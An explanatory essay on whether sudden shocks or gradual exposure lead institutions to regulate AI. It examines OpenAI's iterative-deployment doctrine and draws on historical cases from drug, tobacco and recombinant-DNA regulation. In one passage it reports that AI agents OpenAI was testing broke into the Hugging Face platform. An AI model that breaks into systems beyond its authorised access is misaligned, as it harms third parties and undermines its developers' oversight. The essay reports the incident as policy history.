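# Do shocks or gradual exposure drive institutional responses to AI?

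## What counts as a shock, gradual exposure and an institutional response

Governments, companies, schools, courts and standards bodies have changed some of their practices because of artificial intelligence (AI). People who build and study AI disagree about whether gradual exposure or shocks cause such changes. Gradual exposure is repeated contact with a technology through many small releases or everyday use, without any single event that stands out. A shock is a sudden, datable event that draws wide attention to a technology, whether or not the technology itself changed much. The disagreement matters because OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, cites gradual exposure to defend how it releases AI systems. If institutions wait for shocks, gradual releases could remove the events that would have prompted them to act.

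An institutional response is a change one of these bodies makes because of AI, such as a new statute, a different exam rule or a company's decision to hold back a product. Salience is how much attention the public and decision-makers give an issue at a given time. Either often occurs without the other. For example, an issue can be front-page news for a month without leading to a new rule, and a standards committee can finish its work with almost no outside attention.

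### OpenAI's case for small steps

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successively stronger systems so that people and institutions can adjust along the way. The main early defence of the policy is *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's plan for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a developer could not plan without experience of real use and did better to release weaker systems, watch what happened and correct its mistakes while the stakes were low. It also argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems, experience their benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The policy therefore implies that institutions will find it easier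 to regulate AI if it advances in small steps.

OpenAI said from the start that it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It also expected that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages", which is when adjusting in small steps is hardest.

The doctrine of iterative deployment rests on a belief about how AI progresses, which OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once pictured AGI as a single discontinuous moment. On that view, it makes sense to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than their power warrants, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It now pictures a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to handle the next. Miles Brundage,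 formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the company released GPT-2 gradually and was therefore already practising iterative deployment. His objection does not refute the doctrine but changes its meaning, since on his account a company can proceed in small steps and still hold a system back.

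Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy in April 2026 in *Our principles*. Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy. Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and wrote that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed, so that society's resilience can keep pace (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). By 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI was also proposing shared safety standards and arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

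Altman and Pachocki illustrate resilience with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash testing. The example supports gradualism less than it appears to. Licences and traffic codes accumulated over decades, but the US Congress passed its first general vehicle-safety statute in 1966, within a year of Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and amid a scandal over General Motors' investigation of Nader.

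Altman has conceded that the policy does not always work as intended. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman asked him whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman replied that it all felt "pretty continuous" to him, that "AI and surprise don't go together", and that institutions need time to think about governance before they have to decide in a rush. Fridman had pointed out that outsiders still saw leaps, and Altman agreed. He said "our goal is not to have shock updates to the world", but that the company was "somehow missing the mark" and perhaps should release its systems even more iteratively.

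In the same answer, Altman praised the strategy for getting the world to pay attention and take AGI seriously. So he expects small releases to draw attention while avoiding shocks, which is possible only if attention can build gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the interview on his blog, thezvi, called the attention a double-edged sword but agreed that more incremental releases seemed right in the circumstances.

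### The counterargument

The rival view can be set out as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Institutions act mainly after shocks.
2. Releasing AI in small steps produces fewer shocks.
3. So releasing AI in small steps may produce less institutional action.

Altman gave a psychological reason to believe premise 1. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he complained that people give more weight to dangers that would suit the climax of a film than to dangers that do great harm slowly; they fear living beside a nuclear reactor more than beside a coal plant, although air pollution has killed far more people. Some officials also wait for harm on principle. Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software* describes a senior government adviser who wanted to let AI spread at its own pace and legislate against specific harms once they became apparent.

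OpenAI's own conduct in 2026 also fits the premise. After AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the breach and early evidence about the hacking ability of its coming model, Astra, had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, including some the company had previously declined to endorse, citing the "recent jump in capabilities". These are one firm's explanations of itself, and a firm has an interest in presenting a change of position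 as a response to new facts. They still show that OpenAI, the main advocate of gradual adjustment, made its own changes quickly.

Premise 1 would be refuted if institutions had adopted a substantial number of measures with no shock before them, or if adoptions clustered no more tightly after headline events than after placebo dates, on which nothing notable happened. Shocks that lead to no response are weaker evidence against it, because the premise makes shocks close to necessary for action, not sufficient. If most shocks lead to no response, however, losing one makes little difference, and the conclusion becomes less alarming even though the premise still holds.

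Premise 2 is open to three objections. A small technical step might cause a large shock, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate because OpenAI built it on a family of models already available to developers. A shock might also be unrelated to the release schedule, as with the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Finally, it is unclear what counts as a small step. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) points out that as progress speeds up, the same interval covers a larger gain in capability, so a company could keep its usual release schedule and still deliver increasingly large jumps.

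Patel also questions the comparison behind premise 2. The premise compares small public steps with large public steps, but the real alternative may be no public step at all, with companies privately using their best models to build better ones. He proposes that no company should use a model to develop its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days, partly because he thinks release helps in "waking up the public and governments". Secrecy might lead to a greater shock later, but that shock might come too late to be useful. The same uncertainty about timing is the weak point of AI safety strategies that count on a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to change behaviour without itself being a catastrophe.

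Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if gradual exposure does not generate enough action to make up for the loss. Steady rule-making that was as far-reaching and lasting as the shock-driven kind would defeat the argument. There is some reason to doubt that exposure alone produces this much action, because people cannot adapt to abilities they have never encountered, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". The argument also leaves out the quality of institutional responses. Altman's worry about rushed decisions concerns their quality, and a law that a legislature writes in a panic could be worse than a later one or none at all.

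### Theories in which change comes in bursts

Political scientists debated this problem long before AI. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest worse harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and organised interests lose their usual head start in defining the problem. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similarly dramatic events had quite different effects. Organised scientists and engineers had reforms to promote after earthquakes, while hurricanes mostly lacked such a constituency and prompted less discussion of new policy. "Shock" is a broader term than "focusing event", because a product launch that hurts nobody can be a shock.

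John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why preparation matters so much. Drawing largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, Kingdon describes three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A disaster, a new government or a routine budget deadline can open one. Windows close when attention moves on or when participants feel they have done enough. Lehane's title also refers to a policy window, but the one he fears losing closes when AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them, which could happen while public attention is still high.

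Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology to describe long periods of stable policy interrupted by short bursts of change. A small circle of officials, firms and experts controls an issue as long as others share the circle's favourable view of it. When that view loses support, opponents take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government, each defeat for the old circle makes another more likely, and policy changes fast. In later work on US budgets, Baumgartner and Jones found a matching pattern in yearly spending, with more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer middling ones, than a bell curve would predict. They attribute this to limited attention, because institutions ignore signals until they no longer can and then overcorrect.

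This theory only partly supports premise 1, because a burst does not need an outside shock. In Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case, American nuclear power, the tone of public debate had turned hostile and reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Pressure from many small AI releases could in principle build up and lead to a burst in the same way.

"Up and Down with Ecology" (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in five phases, which Downs calls the issue-attention cycle. At first, the problem exists but only specialists care. The public then discovers it with alarm and is confident that it can be solved. In the third phase people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth they lose interest. Finally, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Downs added that agencies and programmes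 created near the peak usually outlive the attention that produced them. If he is right, a shock can have lasting effects even though attention fades, provided that someone uses the attention to set up an organisation with staff and a budget before the cost becomes clear.

### Theories of slow change

Charles Lindblom's "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) is the classic account of incrementalism. Lindblom argued that officials cannot weigh every option against every value, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, try one, see what goes wrong and adjust again. He later argued that frequent small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large reform. Iterative deployment closely resembles this approach, including its distrust of planning from theory.

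Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only where present policies are roughly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them change little. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. The method also assumes that people can undo a bad step. Littlejohn, who advises the conservative think-tank American Compass, criticizes iterative deployment for making this assumption. He argues that developers can patch software after a faulty release, but societies are easier to break than to repair, so the innovator should carry the burden of proof.

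*Explaining Institutional Change* (James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, 2010) identifies four ways in which institutions change, often without a crisis. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, lawmakers add new rules alongside the old ones. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose, as when a regulator applies an old consumer-protection law to a chatbot. In drift, a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect, as when a school's plagiarism policy covers copying from other people but not text from a chatbot.

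Conversion and drift make the counterargument harder to test. Someone who counts only new laws will miss conversion, and so will understate what gradual exposure achieves. They will also miss drift, in which protection weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it. According to the counterargument, a smooth release leads to drift, as everyone grows used to the technology and the old rules stop working without much notice.

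### The four response stages and the problem of dates

"Response" can mean anything from a hearing to a fine, so comparing cases needs a common scale. This section uses four stages, illustrated with the example of speeding traffic outside a school.

| Stage | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People with power to act begin to discuss the problem | Parents raise the speeding at a council meeting |
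| Proposal | Someone puts a specific change in writing | A councillor drafts a lower speed limit |
| Adoption | The responsible body commits itself to the change | The council votes for the limit |
| Enforcement | Someone checks compliance and acts on breaches | Police fine drivers who exceed it |

Many responses stop partway, and the stages need not happen in order. For example, the councillor may have had the draft for years before any parent complained.

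The date of adoption can mislead when a law, rule or standard was a measure in preparation, meaning that its drafting had begun before the shock it is later credited to. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. From those dates alone, the Act looks like a seventeen-month response to the spill, but Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s.

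The spill still made a difference, since it helped to end a long deadlock. On Kingdon's account, a ready draft is part of how shocks work, so an early drafting date does not by itself refute premise 1. The test is whether the measure would have passed without the shock, at about the same time and in about the same form. A shock may start a measure, speed it up or change its content. The evidence for these effects is, respectively, the date of the first draft, a timetable that suddenly shortens, and clauses that appear only in versions written after the event.

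OpenAI's endorsements of September 2026 show how easily the order of shock and response can be confused. Lehane tied the company's change of mind to a recent jump in capabilities, but all four California bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. The jump may explain the endorsements, but it cannot explain why legislators wrote the bills unless they drafted them after it.

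Dates can also hide a response to a shock. A shock may prompt a ministry to begin work on a law that takes three years to pass, and a count of the laws adopted in the six months after the shock would not include it.

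## US drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 are the standard American examples of regulation after disaster. Each became law within a year of news that a medicine had killed or maimed people. But Congress was already considering a reform bill in both cases, so the question is how much the disasters changed the outcome.

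### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, was already used safely as a tablet and a powder when the S.E. Massengill Company, a Tennessee firm, decided to sell it as a liquid. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in September 1937. Victims, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the product, and with help from local officials they recovered all but about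 six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people; Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, reports 107 deaths, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports the deaths of 71 adults and 34 children.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implies a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

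Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 Act for more than four years. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a lawyer who helped write the first draft, gives the fullest account of their campaign. Officials of the Department of Agriculture, which then housed the FDA, drafted a bill in the spring of 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide sprays, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on these residues. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that field. The Senate passed one version in 1935 and the House another in 1936, but the bill died when the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA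 authority over advertising that affected health. The Senate tried again in March 1937, and the House had still not acted when the deaths began.

These drafts would have given the FDA firmer grounds for seizing the Elixir, but Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if one of them had been law. The drafts still left the agency to police drugs mainly after the fact. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky each introduced a bill to control new drugs before they went on sale, and a House committee put Chapman's version into the main bill. Under the Act that President Franklin Roosevelt signed in June 1938, the manufacturer of a new drug had to send the FDA reports of its safety tests and could sell the drug unless the agency objected within a set period. As Lehnhard points out, the manufacturer did not have to prove that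 the drug worked.

The evidence that the disaster changed the law's content is stronger than the evidence that it made a law possible. The safety clause appears only in versions written after the deaths. The disaster's effect on timing is harder to judge. Ballentine concludes that the incident hastened a stalled bill, but Cavers recalled that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The reformers worried instead that Congress might pass a law without the provisions they thought essential.

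Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and that anger pushes politicians to regulate. They criticize scholars for repeating this story without testing it. According to Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) in *Recalibrating risk*, Carpenter and Sin also point out that the fact that a law followed a tragedy does not explain how the tragedy led to the law.

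Public outcry is an incomplete explanation, because the deaths drew much more attention than the bill did. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the Elixir, and a mother whose child had died wrote to Roosevelt asking him to stop such sales. But few people knew about the bill. The *New York Times* apparently ran only one front-page story about it in five years, on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers reports that five months after the bill passed, consumer groups were still asking the FDA what had become of it.

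Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had helped to draft the 1933 bill. In 1937 he called the mislabelling charge against the Elixir "technical and trivial" and argued that only a new law could prevent more deaths. He also reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for several years. Those deaths and injuries had not led Congress to require safety tests, but about 100 deaths from the Elixir in two months did. The contrast fits premise 1, that institutions act mainly after shocks, although the Elixir also had a single maker to blame and many child victims.

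### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 law grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. In December 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, opened hearings on why medicines cost so much more to buy than to make. Witnesses also complained that companies promoted expensive new drugs that were no better than old ones, so the debate over prices came to include whether drugs worked. Kefauver's bill of April 1961 would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs were effective. The industry opposed the bill. In June 1962 opponents of the bill on the Senate Judiciary Committee agreed on a much weaker version with Kennedy administration officials, without consulting Kefauver.

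Meanwhile, doctors in Europe and Australia had discovered that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children, and the German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The drug had never gone on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had repeatedly told the American applicant that its evidence of safety was inadequate. She was using the clause Congress had added after the Elixir deaths. But the 1938 Act exempted drugs meant for research, and the American applicant had used this exemption to give thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors in the United States.

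In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. Within weeks senators had strengthened the bill again. Both chambers passed it without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that a drug was effective. The FDA had to approve a new drug before it went on sale, and a company could no longer start selling one just because the agency had not responded. The amendments also tightened control of drug trials and required researchers, with some exceptions, to obtain patients' consent. The law left out compulsory licensing of patents, the main remedy Kefauver had proposed for high prices.

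The 1962 law's efficacy requirement had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused. The drug worked well as a sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy would not have protected anyone. The law's rules on drug trials addressed the danger in the US much more directly. The Elixir deaths had led to a new clause in the 1938 law, whereas thalidomide mostly revived one that Kefauver had already written for other reasons.

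### How a disaster moves a stalled bill

The two histories suggest a mechanism with four steps.

1. A draft exists, written for reasons of its own. The 1933 bill was meant to repair an obsolete statute, and Kefauver's was meant to lower prices.
2. Opponents block or weaken it. They can do so cheaply while the work takes place in committee rooms and few voters are watching.
3. The shock raises the cost of blocking. Medicine companies depended on customers' trust, and Cavers believed that the fear of losing it had restrained them even before the Elixir deaths. Afterwards it was much harder to argue in public against testing drugs for safety.
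4. The text shifts towards the harm in the news. The Senate passed Copeland's separate bill on new drugs without debate in May 1938, although in 1933 the drafters had stayed well clear of any licensing system.

Kingdon's policy window covers the moment when these conditions meet, but step 3 applies unevenly, because the shock made some clauses politically harder to block and hardly affected others. In March 1938, only five months after the deaths, Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, and reformers lost that fight for good. In June the apple growers persuaded the House to accept a court-review clause so damaging that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften it. The growers' dispute was about spray residues, so the children's deaths did not help reformers there. The same pattern probably explains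 why the efficacy rule survived in 1962 and the patent rule did not, since efficacy at least concerned whether medicines deserved doctors' trust.

Thalidomide had this effect in Washington even though most of the injuries were in other countries. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) includes "proximity" among the factors that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. Proximity here means whether people see a disaster as having implications for themselves, wherever it happened. Americans had good reason to see thalidomide this way, because the drug had come close to approval and some American women had already taken it. Balleisen also lists the severity of the harm, the presence of villains and victims, the way people tell the story, repeated disasters, and how much work a government has already put into stalled reforms.

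### Kahn's test of five environmental disasters

Two drug laws cannot show how often this happens. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, looked for a general effect in the US House of Representatives. He chose five disasters:

- toxic waste at Love Canal, New York (1978)
- the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania (1979)
- the gas leak at Bhopal, India (1984)
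- the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986)
- the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska (1989)

His data covered 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002, which the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected as important and marked with a pro-environment side. Fifteen of them concerned one of the five disasters and took place soon afterwards. Kahn compared how the same representative voted on these bills and on other environmental bills in the same year. In simplified form, he estimated:

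Probability of a pro-environment vote = representative's usual tendency + year effect + B × (1 if the bill followed a disaster, otherwise 0) + controls for ideology

Kahn found that B was negative, whereas it should be positive if disasters make legislators more willing to regulate. Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on disaster bills and 2.1 points more likely not to vote on them, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8%.

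Kahn argues that disasters change which bills come to a vote. On average, sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side 73% of the time, compared with 57% for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. He could not measure how strict each bill was, but he inferred that committed environmentalists used the opportunity to propose stricter bills, which lost them moderate votes. When he controlled for the sponsor's record in the years to 1998, the negative effect shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. On this reading, disasters did not make legislators hostile to regulation, but he also found no general rise in their willingness to support it.

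The effect varied widely between disasters. Representatives were 15 points more likely to vote for the environmental side on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Love Canal also led to Superfund, a programme to clean up abandoned waste sites, which had cost about $30 billion by 2000. The regulatory programmes that followed the other four disasters were relatively minor. Kahn attributes this difference to the number of sites and the lack of an active owner to fine. In the university's announcement, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), he stressed that the disasters had not reduced regulation and said that they were "polarizing" Congress.

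Kahn's design cannot settle whether disasters cause laws, because the League usually leaves out near-unanimous votes, and shocks may affect those votes most. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend more on training nuclear inspectors, and that vote is not in the data. A similar rule for drug legislation would have excluded the unanimous votes of 1962. Kahn's results are therefore most informative about contested bills, where a shock seems to widen divisions as well as create opportunities.

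### Why famous disasters mislead

The best-known disasters are a poor sample from which to judge how institutions usually behave. People remember the Elixir deaths partly because they led to a law. A disaster that led to nothing is less likely to appear in a history of regulation, so the histories make shocks look more dependable than they are. This is selection bias. A fair test would need examples of all four combinations:

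| | Significant regulation followed | Little or no regulation followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide, Love Canal | Perhaps Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and mass shootings in the United States |
| **No disaster** | The US Acid Rain Program of 1990 | Most problems in most years |

The Katrina, Sandy, mass-shooting and acid-rain examples come from the closing chapter of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a book on how governments respond to crises. Its ten case studies cover offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The editors say they chose crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to study how regulation changes rather than whether it does. The book therefore cannot show how often crises lead to regulatory change. Even among these crises, the responses ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic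 measures that disguised inaction. In his 2014 presentation, Balleisen suggested, with a question mark, that the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster was limited or cosmetic.

The top-left cell can be misleading on its own. Suppose a legislature passes a major safety law in one year out of ten, whether or not there has been a disaster. Over a long enough period, some laws will follow disasters by chance. A historian who collected only those cases would have a convincing list of disasters that seemed to lead to laws, even though the disasters had made no difference.

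Searching backwards from a law creates the same problem. Kahn opens with the 1969 fire on Cleveland's polluted Cuyahoga River and the Clean Water Act three years later. The fire may well have mattered, but in many areas of policy, any three-year period includes some alarming event. Placebo dates guard against mistaking such a coincidence for a cause. Shortening the interval doesn't fully solve the problem, because regulation often comes a decade or more after a crisis, as Balleisen notes.

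Selection bias does not invalidate the evidence from the successive drafts of the 1938 Act, but it limits what the Act can show about other laws. Important rules that no disaster preceded, such as the Acid Rain Program, also have to be counted. The regulation of cigarettes, which killed far more people than the Elixir but never all at once, is a harder case for premise 1.

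## Cigarettes and recombinant DNA: rules made without a single disaster

Congress regulated cigarettes without a sudden cluster of deaths to prompt it, but took about half a century to do so. Recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms, had not harmed anyone when scientists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, yet federal rules followed within two years. In both cases an expert warning helped prompt the rules, as a disaster did for the drug laws, but the biologists responded much faster than Congress had on cigarettes.

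### The slow case against cigarettes

Long exposure to cigarettes made people comfortable with them. Smoking was an ingrained habit by the start of the twentieth century, and many doctors smoked too. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* quotes a writer who in 1922 thought it more reasonable to be suspicious of people who abstained. This is evidence against the hope that institutions will adapt to a technology just by being exposed to it. However, lung cancer is an unusually hard danger to notice because it usually appears decades after a person starts smoking.

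The incidence of lung cancer among men over 45 in Britain rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, and some experts at first attributed the rise to better diagnosis. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in London, published case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not by asking both groups about their past. Doll and Hill found that 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. Critics could still object that patients misremembered their habits, or that some unknown trait led people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

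E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn dealt with the memory problem by asking a large group of men about their smoking and then recording who died. Their first results, in 1954, unsettled the public, and cigarette consumption fell by 6% that year before rising again. Scientists and officials softened the message. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* shows that they usually blamed "excessive" smoking, and that the US Surgeon General was still using the word in testimony in 1957. Smokers could easily decide that the warning didn't apply to them.

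The cigarette companies used these years to protect their sales. Their executives met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public-relations firm, and the next month they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to fund research into smoking and health, and for decades they used that research to suggest that scientists had not settled the question. They also sold filter cigarettes to worried customers, and by 1960 filters made up about half the market. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

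### The 1964 report as a planned shock

On 11 January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry's advisory committee concluded that cigarettes were a hazard "of sufficient importance in the United States to warrant appropriate remedial action". The committee linked smoking to lung cancer and chronic bronchitis and found that smokers had a 70% higher death rate, according to The Pulse of NH's *Smoking rate among US adults drops to record low*. Officials released the report on a Saturday, partly to limit its effect on the stock market and partly to make the Sunday newspapers.

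Little of this was new to specialists. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* notes that Surgeons General had already said in 1957 and 1959 that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer, and that earlier expert committees had agreed. The 1964 committee added explicit criteria, set out in advance, for deciding whether one thing causes another, such as whether different studies agree and whether the exposure comes before the disease. It also had unusual credibility, because Terry had let the tobacco industry object to proposed members.

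The report counts as a shock because it was sudden, datable and widely noticed, even though the underlying facts had hardly changed. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because no sudden harm had occurred. Within about a week the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements, and in July 1965 Congress passed a labelling law. The report led to a federal rule in eighteen months, after fourteen years of published evidence had produced none. Some of the response was less helpful. According to *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, Terry himself advised people who would not give up tobacco to switch to pipes or cigars, and cigar sales boomed.

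The companies could not stop the labelling law, but they shaped it. The label said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred the FTC until 1969 from requiring warnings in advertisements, and stopped states from requiring labels of their own.

### Half a century of smaller steps

The next federal measure was an example of conversion. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission decided that its fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues, applied to cigarette advertisements. Stations had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per person fell while the messages ran. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Most of the free messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and consumption rose again for a few years.

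Indoor smoking laws began with state and local governments. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975, and hundreds of towns and cities followed. Tobacco companies found it harder to lobby hundreds of councils than one Congress. A Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke in 1986 strengthened the case for these laws, but many of them passed without a major national news event to prompt them. They are the best evidence from tobacco that institutions can act without a shock.

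The last big step, giving the FDA authority over cigarettes, took much longer. The agency claimed that authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, though it forbade the agency to ban cigarettes outright. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the Act. There were also shocks in the years before the Act. In 1994 seven tobacco executives swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and leaked documents soon showed that people inside the industry had long known otherwise.

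| Year | Step | US adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Case-control studies | No comparable figure |
| 1965 | Warning-label law | 42.4% |
| 1970 | Congress votes for the broadcast advertising ban | About 37% |
| 1975 | Minnesota's indoor smoking law | About 37% (1974) |
| 1990 | Smoking ban on nearly all domestic flights | About 26% |
| 2009 | Tobacco Control Act | About 21% |
| 2025 | No new federal step | 9.1% (preliminary) |

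The 1965 figure comes from *Notes from the Field*, a bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the 2025 figure from Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026), which cites the same national survey. Smoking had already halved when Congress passed its most far-reaching law. The dates don't show how much each rule contributed, because prices and habits were changing too. Fortune (2026) credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education and the falling social acceptability of smoking. According to the American Lung Association, the smoking rate fell by 64% among people aged 45 to 64 between 1965 and 2022, compared with 73% among all adults, so much of the overall decline probably came from younger people who never started.

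CDC's *50th Anniversary of the First Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* (2014) credits tobacco control, which developed gradually, with averting nearly 8 million deaths since 1964. But smoking remains the country's leading cause of preventable death, and some of the recent progress consists of people using e-cigarettes instead. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million, according to UC Davis' *CDC's MMWR on Tobacco Product Use Among Adults*.

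### Scientists pause their own experiments

The recombinant DNA controversy began with one planned experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she intended to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the work. Fredrickson (1991) recounts this in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, when it issued its rules for this research, so he was describing his own policy.

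In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together DNA carrying resistance to two antibiotics and put it into *E. coli*. Scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published a letter with four recommendations:

- Scientists everywhere should defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to multiply in other cells.
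- They should think carefully before linking animal DNA to DNA from bacteria or their viruses.
- NIH should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Researchers should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Both had helped to organise the campaign, but their claim is plausible because the pause lasted only a few months and covered only some experiments.

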